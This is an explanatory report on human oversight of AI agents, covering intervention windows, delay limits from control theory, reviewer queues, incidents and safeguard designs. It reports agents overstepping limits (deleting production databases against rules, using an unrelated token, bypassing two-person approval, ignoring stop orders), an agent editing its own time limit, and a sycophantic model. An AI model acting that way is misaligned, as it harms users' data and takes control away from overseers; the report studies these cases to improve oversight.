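Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent relies on the model's judgement. The software ranks the agents at the start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something a lower-ranked one has read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected part. In the example with the trial copy, the lower-ranked agent corrected one setting in 6.4 seconds, while starting over took about 29 seconds.

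They compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks:

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | 87% of runs ended in a wrong state |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run, with each agent waiting for the other |
| Version checks and restarts | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per run, 1.83 times the tokens |
| Notices and repairs | 1.4 times | In 5% of runs, an agent misjudged a notice |

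Lyu and colleagues designed every pair to conflict, so locks and restarts would add less overhead in ordinary work. CoAgent also needs a way to undo each action. It can't undo payments or emails, so an agent has to wait until all higher-ranked agents have finished before sending one.

### Systems that offer no such check

All these defences work only if the system that holds the data supports them. STORM and CoAgent provide that support by routing every action through their own software, but they can't detect a change that a person makes directly. If a service accepts neither conditions nor keys, the agent can only check the current state before it tries again, and the state can still change between the check and the retry.

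Web pages are the most common case. A browser can't freeze a page while an agent checks it and clicks, so a gap of 0.13 seconds remained in Jiang and colleagues' test. They propose that browsers let an agent submit a click with a condition, such as the expected price, and refuse the click if the condition no longer holds. Until browsers support this, a shop's server can reject an order whose stated price is out of date.

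Physical processes rarely offer locks or version checks. An agent that sees an empty loading bay on camera and sends in a truck can't lock the bay, and no version number changes when a person steps into it. Engineers can sometimes build the check into the equipment instead. A sensor that stops the truck when someone is in front of it keeps checking while the truck moves, however old the agent's picture of the bay is.

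## When a late human correction can no longer work

A version check stops an outdated write before it happens, but people usually correct an agent after seeing what it did. Whether a late correction still works depends on how the harm develops in the meantime. The harm can add up steadily, grow by itself, become permanent in a single step, or end before the correction arrives.

### The time budget

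To correct an agent, someone has to notice the mistake, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and send an order, which then has to take effect. The total time these steps take is the oversight delay, and it must be shorter than the intervention window.

Suppose an agent starts deleting customer records at 14:00 because it mistakes them for duplicates. The last backup that contains them expires at 16:00, so a human has 120 minutes to notice the error and restore the records.

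| Step | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that records are missing | 20 | 14:20 |
| Find out why | 25 | 14:45 |
| Decide, after reaching a manager | 40 | 15:25 |
| Send the order | 5 | 15:30 |
| Stop the agent and secure the backup | 10 | 15:40 |

The correction works with 20 minutes to spare. If the first person noticed half an hour later, the correction would fail. An instant alarm would save 20 minutes, and letting the first reviewer stop the agent without asking a manager could save up to 40.

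*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need before they can act: authority, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. The intervention must also be available and suit the situation. If a reviewer lacks any of these, the time in which a correction would work can run out before they act, however early the alarm came.

### Harm that adds up steadily

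Suppose an agent refunds every customer $5 too much and handles 12 refunds an hour. The loss is proportional to the delay, so it reaches $60 if a human corrects the agent after one hour and $600 if the correction comes after ten. The later correction still prevents all further loss.

Researchers in online learning, where a program adjusts its behaviour as results come in, have proved a similar result. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, study an agent with an adjustable level of caution. The level rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. Each action causes a loss between 0 and 1, and the agent always has a safe default action that causes none. If the result of every action arrives at most D actions later, the average loss after n actions is at most

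α + (c + D) / n,

where α is the loss rate that the operator is willing to accept and c depends on the starting level of caution.

With α at 5%, c at 10 and a delay of 100 actions, the limit is 16% after 1,000 actions and 6.1% after 10,000. Without the delay, it would be 6% and 5.1%. Multiplying by n shows that the delay adds at most D to the total loss. This is again the rate times the delay, with each of the 100 actions before the first result counted as doing the greatest possible harm.

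Overman and Bayati point out that in practice true results often arrive only for some actions or come from a judge who can be wrong.

### Harm that grows by itself

Now suppose an agent saves a wrong instruction in its notes and other agents copy it into theirs, so that the number of wrong notes, x, doubles every hour. An error with growth rate p doubles in a time of 0.693/p, so p is 0.693 per hour here. People remove wrong notes in proportion to the latest count, which is τ hours old:

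dx/dt = p · x(t) − k · x(t − τ).

If x changes slowly, the old count is about x − τ · dx/dt. Putting this into the equation gives

(1 − kτ) · dx/dt = −(k − p) · x.

The number of wrong notes falls if k is larger than p, so that removal outpaces copying, and kτ is smaller than 1. Both can be true only if pτ is below 1. The approximation is too strict about k when the delay is short, but an exact calculation gives the same limit on pτ. It also gives the range of gains that work:

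| Age of the count | Smallest gain, per hour | Largest gain, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.69 | 5.85 |
| 30 minutes | 0.69 | 2.72 |
| 60 minutes | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| 80 minutes | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 87 minutes or more | none | none |

In the server example, the surplus did not grow by itself, so a weaker reaction could always make up for a longer delay. Here the error does grow by itself, and a reaction weaker than its growth rate p cannot stop it. Proportional correction therefore has to act within 1/p, or 1.44 doubling times.

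A controller that also reacts to how fast the error is changing can tolerate longer delays, but only up to a limit. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) proved a limit for all linear time-invariant controllers, whose response doubles when the error doubles and follows the same rule at all times. If one such controller must handle every delay from zero up to some maximum, that maximum cannot exceed 2/p, or 2.89 doubling times. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, restate the formula behind this limit for errors that also oscillate as they grow.

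In the simplest systems with one growing error, a controller can be designed to tolerate a delay arbitrarily close to 2/p. Middleton and Miller warn that such a controller isn't practical, because a small mistake in the strength of its corrections can make the system unstable.

There are two ways around the limit. Middleton and Miller cite earlier proofs that a controller whose rule changes over time can tolerate any delay. If the delay is known, a predictor can also compensate for it, because the predictor has to handle only that one delay.

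Prediction has a price, however. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that a linear controller, however well designed, amplifies measurement errors in the worst case by at least

e^(pτ).

Errors in the count at least double for every doubling time in the delay. With hourly doubling, a three-hour delay amplifies them at least eightfold, and a ten-hour delay about a thousandfold.

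Leong and Doyle illustrate the formula with a person balancing a stick on one hand. People take about 0.3 seconds to react to what they see. With that delay, the smallest possible amplification is about 2.6 for a light stick with an effective length of one metre, and 6.5 for one a quarter as long, which falls faster. Looking at a point halfway up the stick instead of at the top multiplies the amplification by a further 5.8, because that point can seem still while the stick is moving. An overseer who watches a poor indicator may therefore fail even with a short delay.

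### People steering an epidemic

Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, applied these limits to governments that adjust public health measures based on daily case reports. He fitted a simple model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom. A change in measures took 9 to 12 days to show in the reports, while cases doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days before full lockdown. The delay was therefore between 1.7 and 2.8 doubling times, not counting the two to four days Casella allows for choosing a measure and putting it into effect.

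A government also doesn't know exactly how much a measure will reduce infections. To leave a reasonable margin for this, Casella requires the delay to stay below 0.225 doubling times. The table applies his limit and the two earlier ones to the wrong notes:

| Kind of correction | Longest delay in doubling times | With hourly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback with a reasonable safety margin | 0.225 | 13.5 minutes |
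| Proportional correction, at best | 1.44 | 87 minutes |
| Any single linear time-invariant controller | 2.89 | 173 minutes |

By Casella's criterion, governments could hold an epidemic on a planned path only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others on average. Halving the delay would have raised this limit to 1.2.

Strong measures could still end an outbreak because they needed no fine adjustment. If a lockdown brings new infections per case below one, the outbreak shrinks even though the reports are late. But the lockdown has to begin early. Reported new cases kept rising for 9 to 12 days after it started. In Italy, active cases peaked at eight times the level they had reached when the measures began, so a government that waited until its hospitals were half full would have acted far too late.

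### When the power to correct has a limit

So far, people could remove wrong notes as fast as they chose. Suppose instead that they can remove at most u an hour:

dx/dt = p · x − u.

The number falls only if x is below u/p when they start. If x₀ notes were wrong at the beginning, they must start within

τ < (1/p) · ln(u / (p · x₀)).

If the number of wrong notes starts at one and doubles every hour, and people can remove ten an hour, u/p is 14.4 and the deadline for starting is about 3.9 hours. People who start after three hours face eight wrong notes and remove them all in 1.2 hours. If they start after 3.8 hours, they need nearly five hours. If they start after four hours, there are 16 wrong notes, and the number keeps growing however long they work.

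More people help surprisingly little:

| Removals per hour | Latest start |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 hours |
| 20 | 4.9 hours |
| 100 | 7.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 10.5 hours |

Doubling the workforce moves the deadline by one doubling time, so starting an hour earlier is worth as much as twice the staff.

Control engineers learned from accidents that a correction can come too late. In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) warned that no controller of limited power can stabilise an unstable system from every starting point. The printed version (Stein, 2003) describes the X-29, an experimental aircraft whose pitch errors would double in about 0.12 seconds without automatic control. In a simulation, the controller handled small commands, but slightly larger ones made the control surfaces move at their top speed, and the aircraft went out of control.

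Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA re-examination of the X-29, confirms Stein's general conclusion but corrects his account of which parts limited the controls. The X-29 made 374 test flights without an accident, but a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces reached their limits. Engineers redesigned the control rules, but another Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded.

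Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl reactor. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Rules therefore banned sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident in 1986, the power fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators raised it to 200 by pulling out control rods, leaving only six to eight of the required 30 in place. They also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

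When a test then caused steam to build up, the power controller inserted all three available banks of rods at their maximum speed, but this was too little and too slow. Stein estimates that the error grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, so it doubled in less than half a second, and no person could have reacted in time. He argues that the automatic shutdown could have saved the plant until very late in the sequence if it had still been on. Stein calls his account of the accident very simplified, but it shows how a control action fixed at its maximum can fail to stop a growing error.

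### Steps that nobody can undo

Once an agent has emailed a confidential price list to a competitor, an order to stop can't prevent the disclosure, whether it arrives a second later or the next day. If a reviewer needs ten minutes and the agent sends the email two seconds after writing it, a faster reviewer will hardly help, so the agent has to wait for approval before sending.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must oversee agents while they work, because reviewing the finished output doesn't reliably catch errors. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail when agents act faster than people can follow, and that consequential actions may be impossible to reverse.

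A low average rate of harm does not protect against a single disastrous action. A target of 1% harmful actions would allow 100 leaks in 10,000 emails, and one of them might ruin the company. Overman and Bayati therefore say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with checks on individual actions.

An irreversible step can still leave time to limit its consequences. If an agent publishes a password, nobody can undo the disclosure once people have read it, but the owner may have minutes or days to change the password before someone uses it to break in.

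### A correction to a situation that has passed

A late correction can also do harm. Suppose an agent's program overloads a web server, and a person orders a restart. The restart saves $300 in sales if the server is still overloaded when the order takes effect, but if the overload has already ended, it interrupts a working service and loses $100.

Let B be the benefit when the problem still exists, H the harm when it doesn't, and λ the rate at which such problems end. After a delay τ, the problem still exists with probability e^(−λτ), so the correction helps on average only if

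τ < (1/λ) · ln(1 + B/H).

If overloads last 20 minutes on average, the order to restart has to take effect within 28 minutes. If an unnecessary restart does as much harm as a useful one does good, the limit falls to 14 minutes. The calculation assumes that the benefit of a useful restart, B, stays the same while people wait. In practice it often shrinks, which makes the deadline earlier.

An order to stop can also do harm if it arrives in the middle of a task. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave some records in both and some in neither. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats the possible damage from a wrong intervention, and from doing nothing, as part of whether an intervention is feasible.

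As with an agent's own writes, the person can recheck the current state first or attach a condition, such as "restart only if the load is above 90%".

### How a queue lengthens the delay

The oversight delay usually varies with how busy the reviewers are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the basic condition that the number of outputs multiplied by the review time for each must not exceed the reviewers' available time. At one minute per case, one reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour. Long waits begin well below that limit because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others.

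In the simplest queueing model, a case spends an average time of

1 / (μ − a)

between its arrival and the end of its review, where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and a is the number that arrive. With μ at 60:

| Arrivals per hour | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | grows without limit |

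The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times vary randomly around one minute, and that one reviewer takes the cases in order without tiring or pausing. If every review took exactly one minute, the average at 54 arrivals an hour would be 5.5 minutes instead of ten. If a shared fault made many agents raise alarms at once, the average would be longer. The figures are long-run averages, so the backlog after a single morning at 60 cases an hour would still be finite.

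Many corrections can come too late even when the average time is well within the intervention window. In this model, 5% of cases take longer than three times the average. With 54 arrivals an hour, the average is 10 minutes, so 5% of corrections would miss a 30-minute window.

More careful review can make the delay much worse. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that when a reviewer spends longer on each AI draft, every other task waits longer. In its example with 54 arrivals, five extra seconds per case raise the average time from 10 to 43 minutes.

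*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, extends the model to several reviewers who share one queue. Two reviewers who share 108 cases an hour have the same workload each as one reviewer with 54, but each case takes only 5.3 minutes because it can go to whoever is free. Since the rule for sending cases to people also determines how many arrive, *SARC* argues that designers must choose the rule and the number of reviewers together. It calls the arrangement structurally too slow if the average wait is longer than the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. The operator must then add reviewers, send them fewer cases, or block the action until someone approves it.

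Sending fewer cases to human reviewers shortens their queue but leaves more decisions to the machine. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that passes a case to a person when its prediction is unclear. When reviewers are short of time, the system accepts a higher error rate so that fewer cases count as unclear.

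Real reviewers may also change how they work when the queue grows. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. The delay there might stay short while the review gets worse, and waiting time alone would not show the decline.

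*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long items have been waiting for review, how often reviewers overrule agents, and how many planted errors reviewers catch. If the review load exceeds a set limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

### How far the theory applies to people and agents

The time budget applies to any overseer and any agent because it is only a sum of durations. The results for irreversible steps and outdated corrections don't depend on linear behaviour either. The deadline for limited power requires only that harm grows at a rate p and that people can remove at most u per hour, by any method. For example, a review team can correct only so many mistakes per hour. If every uncorrected mistake leads to new ones, the team's queue is the growing harm and its capacity is u.

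The limits of 1/p and 2/p are less certain guides because they apply to controllers that follow a fixed linear rule, which people don't do. A reviewer may ignore ten small errors and then switch off the whole system after the eleventh. Casella acknowledges that no theorem extends the linear limits to every possible policy, but he considers them a useful benchmark. The growth rate is also hard to know in advance and seldom stays constant. The number of wrong notes can't keep doubling once most of the agents have copied them, and the notes might spread faster than expected while few people are watching.

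Doubling times are still a useful unit for judging a delay. If people need three doubling times to respond, they are unlikely to succeed by making many small adjustments, even if they are more flexible than a linear controller.

People can also change p, which the equations treat as fixed. Suppose the overseers wake up after 6.6 hours and find 100 wrong notes. They can remove ten an hour, but they have missed the 3.9-hour deadline, so more notes go wrong each hour than they can repair. If they first stop all agents from copying notes, p drops to zero, and they can remove the 100 wrong notes in ten hours.

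## Human oversight of agents in practice, and designs that tolerate delay

A correction has to take effect within the intervention window, so operators need to know how long people take to step in. Few researchers have timed people overseeing language-model agents, but there are much better measurements for drivers taking over from automated cars.

### How long people take to step in

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 driving studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond when they had to take over. Drivers can take much longer when there is no emergency. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reported times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a simulator.

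A driver who has taken back control may still not be driving well. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels 83 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

Someone taking over from a coding agent probably needs far longer than a driver taking over from an automated car. The driver can see the road, but the person replacing the agent has to find out which files it changed, what it assumed, and which of its requests are still running. Stopping an agent requires less understanding than taking over its work, as long as the agent can stop safely.

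Someone first has to notice the problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the first fault in each. Going by their medians, the fault in a 100-step run would enter at about step 18, and its symptom would appear 67 steps later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. They used a language model for the tracing, so the exact positions are uncertain.

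People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from checking every step to watching for problems, but the figures don't show how many interruptions came in time.

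### How often corrections come too late

The broadest collection of cases comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They checked 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures against the linked news reports, then sorted them into 12 categories by what had gone wrong between the agent and the people around it. An incident could belong to more than one category. They coded autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or observed.

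Five of the categories concern control and correction:

| What went wrong | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
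| Nobody could undo or properly repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Whole collection | 695 | 453 | 242 |

People stopped the agent too late in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. These figures cover only recorded incidents and don't show how often agents fail in use, because an agent that someone stops in time rarely makes the news. Of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed about 230 incidents in all. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and mostly agreed, so the coding was fairly reliable.

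In some of the 60 cases without a timely intervention, the agent was too fast, and in some nothing made it wait. At a financial firm, for example, someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. No step required approval, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

In the 42 failed interventions, people responded, but their response didn't work. A Meta employee watched an agent built on OpenClaw delete her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It carried on until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then she had lost more than 200 messages. Wang, Zhu and colleagues observe that people usually regained control through a different channel from the one they used to give instructions.

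### Three incidents from mistake to stop

Stopping an agent and repairing the damage are separate tasks, and an incident may allow only one of them:

| | PocketOS, 2026 | Knight Capital, 2012 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An agent deletes the database on 24 April | Faulty orders start when the market opens at 9:30 | OpenAI releases the update on 24 and 25 April |
| Notice | Within 10 minutes | Unread warnings from 8:01, and staff see odd positions at the open | Clear to OpenAI by 27 April |
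| Stop | Impossible, since the deletion took 9 seconds | After about 45 minutes | Partial fix late on 27 April, then a rollback from 28 April |
| Repair | Data recovered by 27 April | None, with a loss of over $460 million | Old version back after about 24 hours |

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when its login details failed to match. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups.

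Crane alerted the cloud provider, Railway, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether the data could be recovered. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) includes his 27 April message saying that Railway had recovered everything.

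The recovery worked because Railway kept separate disaster backups. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that restoring the data took about an hour. Most of the delay therefore came before the technical work, as in the OpenAI incident where the stop came two and a half hours after a person began the review. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the deletion also made the backups look unavailable on screen.

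Railway had received a warning eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April. An employee answered that a deletion through this programming interface was immediate and permanent, whereas the website allowed 48 hours to undo one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop a single action, from systemic oversight, which changes the system after a pattern emerges. Real-time oversight could not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but Railway had time to change the system after the earlier report.

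*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs a trading failure at Knight Capital, a large US stock trading firm. The program that sent the orders was conventional software, not an AI agent. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and a new setting activated old code that was still on that server. While processing 212 customer orders, the old code kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had filled the customers' requests, and it made four million trades.

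Knight's system had sent 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and its figures lagged because of the heavy trading. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. They could have stopped the system at any time during the 45 minutes of trading, but the completed trades were binding, and Knight lost about $10 million per minute.

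OpenAI describes the third case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test scores and a trial with users looked good, and it had no release test for sycophancy.

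The problem became clear after two days of monitoring. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the effect, and then restored the previous version over about 24 hours. This worked because OpenAI still had the old model and ran the service itself, but it could not take back answers people had already read.

### Approval before irreversible steps

If an agent has to wait for approval before acting, a slow reviewer delays the work but can still prevent harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests choosing where controls matter most by considering how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could reverse it, and how much the agent can reach. Payments, deletions and outgoing messages count as irreversible.

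Human oversight mainly takes people's time and attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence on attention. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one approval request per session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 13.6% rejected the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

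An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that the testers caught, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with this check, and the testers may have been less motivated because they were not protecting their own files. Still, better motivation would have to make people far more careful to close the gap.

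Whether a request is worthwhile depends mainly on the danger of the step. Let p be the chance that a step is harmful, L the damage it would do, h the share of harmful steps the reviewer catches, and c the cost of asking. Asking pays if

p · h · L > c.

Suppose a request takes ten seconds of a person's time, worth 17 cents, and a mistake would cost $10,000. With h at 13.6%, asking about a step that has a one in 100 chance of being harmful saves $13.60 on average. If the chance is one in 100,000, asking saves about one cent, which is less than the person's time is worth. Requests about such low-risk steps also wear down the attention that people need for riskier ones.

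An agent can get around an approval step that depends on its cooperation. PocketOS's agent broke written rules against destructive actions, and Replit's agent deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also describe how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it skip the usual two-person approval. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The system that carries out the action therefore has to enforce the approval, and the agent must not be able to waive it.

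### Holding periods and undo

A holding period lets the agent finish its work but delays when the result becomes final. Railway now keeps all deleted volumes for 48 hours, including those that agents delete through its API. With that rule in place, PocketOS could have undone the deletion within minutes.

The right length depends on how long people take to notice a mistake. If that time averages m and varies as in the earlier model of random changes, a holding period H catches a share of

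1 − e^(−H/m).

If people take an average of 12 hours to notice a mistake, a one-hour hold catches 8% of mistakes and a 48-hour hold catches 98%. Weekends lower the real figure. The deletion at PocketOS happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour hold would have ended on Sunday afternoon, too early for a company that didn't look at its systems until Monday.

Holding deleted data takes up storage space and keeps confidential data after its owner wanted it gone. Holds also delay useful actions. For example, a two-day hold on payments makes every supplier wait two more days. A hold on messages works only before they are sent.

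An undo function covers only the actions its designers thought of. In another Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted data with a command inside the database, and staff answered that the safeguard for deleted volumes did not apply. Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

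Restoring an earlier state may also leave the cause in place. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Limits on rate and size

A limit on rate caps the harm that can build up before anyone responds. If an operator can bear a loss of B and a correction may take as long as τ, the agent should be able to cause a loss of at most

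B/τ

per hour. Suppose a shop can bear $6,000 in wrong refunds. Overnight, when a correction may take 12 hours, the agent should pay out at most $500 an hour. During the day, when someone can respond within an hour, it can pay out $6,000. So a tighter limit can make up for slower oversight.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained positions, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. Over the 45 minutes, Knight built up positions worth $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, enforcing the limit automatically would have stopped the orders within a second. The SEC found that Knight had no firm-wide limits that could block orders automatically.

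Limits also block legitimate work when demand jumps. A product recall might bring a thousand valid refunds in one afternoon, and someone then has to raise the limit quickly and lower it again afterwards. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) recommends that such interventions expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to reverse them.

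A rate limit gives little protection against a single disastrous email. If it applies to each payment separately, an agent can also get around it by splitting one large payment into several, so the limit has to apply to the total.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts a whole activity when something looks abnormal, without waiting for a person to decide. Stock and futures exchanges have used such stops for decades.

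A five-second trading halt seems to have helped during the US market crash of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by US regulators, describes how the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in a major stock index future while its price was falling rapidly. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause was too short for anyone to investigate the cause, but it gave buyers time to return. A single episode can't show what would have happened without the pause.

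The threshold can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading when share prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation. As prices approach the threshold, traders who fear being unable to sell later rush to sell, which makes a halt more likely. Software with a deadline might similarly rush its work before an expected stop, though the market evidence doesn't show that language-model agents do this.

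An agent must not be able to alter its own automatic stop. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

A stop can also be partial. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Herrmann describes other steps short of a full shutdown, such as pausing until a situation has passed or taking over one part of the task. Many of the products that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected offered no option between full operation and switching the function off.

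### A safe default when contact is lost

An agent can lose contact with its overseer because a network fails or the overseer stops paying attention. A safe default is what the agent does when this happens. For example, the overseer's console could send a signal every minute, and the agent could be set to start no new actions after three minutes without one. The agent would then work unsupervised for at most three minutes plus the time it takes to finish its current action.

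A short time limit causes more false alarms. If the network loses 5% of signals at random, three in a row go missing about once every six days. With a limit of two minutes, the agent would stop needlessly about every seven hours.

The signal should show that a person is paying attention, like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressing. In a fatal Tesla crash cited by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The car gave seven visual and six audible warnings, but Autopilot stayed on. Warnings work only if the driver responds, whereas a safe default could have slowed the car without a response.

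Engineers have to test a system's default response to lost contact as carefully as its normal operation. In August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone lost contact with its operators. A software fault stopped it from returning to base as it should have, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control, according to The New York Times's *Navy Drone Violated Washington Airspace* (2010).

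For a software agent, the safe action depends on the task. An agent drafting a report can stop. One halfway through moving customer records may first need to finish the current batch or restore the previous one. The practical evidence for safe defaults comes mainly from vehicles and machines, where engineers can usually list the safe states in advance. That list is much harder to write for an agent that works across many programs.

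### Approvals tied to what the human saw

A person's approval can go stale, as in the earlier example of a refund limit that drops while the refund waits for approval. The approval should record the exact action, the facts the person relied on and an expiry time. The system that carries out the action should refuse to proceed if those facts have changed or the approval has expired. This works like the version checks that protect an agent's own writes, but applies to its overseer's decisions.

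Railway's website offers part of this. It collects proposed changes, shows them as a list of differences, and applies none until the user confirms. The user then approves specific changes without having to rely on the agent's description of them.

The drawback is that people have to approve some actions twice. If the relevant facts change every two hours on average and a reviewer takes 30 minutes to answer, 22% of approvals will be out of date when they arrive. Each repeated request adds to reviewers' work, so the conditions should cover only facts that could change the decision, as they do in ATR, the prototype that checks the conditions behind a pending action. ATR's tests did not involve human reviewers, so they don't show whether people notice what changed when the same request comes back.

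### Setting limits beforehand or staying in the loop

Many developers conclude that people should decide in advance what an agent may do, and that software should enforce those limits. No reviewer can respond within nine seconds, and an agent that waits for approval at every step loses much of its value. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* argues that better warnings are not enough and that a system should make catastrophic actions impossible to start. Herrmann wants people to keep the power to intervene, but also cites EU guidelines according to which intervening in every decision may be neither possible nor desirable.

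Anthropic supports this position with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Critics answer that people who rarely intervene lose the ability to do it well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies to AI agents an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. She argued that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and knows about its current state, yet the operator has to take over in the situations the machine can't handle. Passi and Singh, who studied the use of coding agents in a biology laboratory, add that a reliable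 agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting errors.

They also object to how this arrangement distributes blame. A user with a pause button may be formally responsible for a failure but have no way to tell when to press it. In their view, people can intervene in time only if they understand the system, can see its actions and have real control over it, and users can't create these conditions by themselves.

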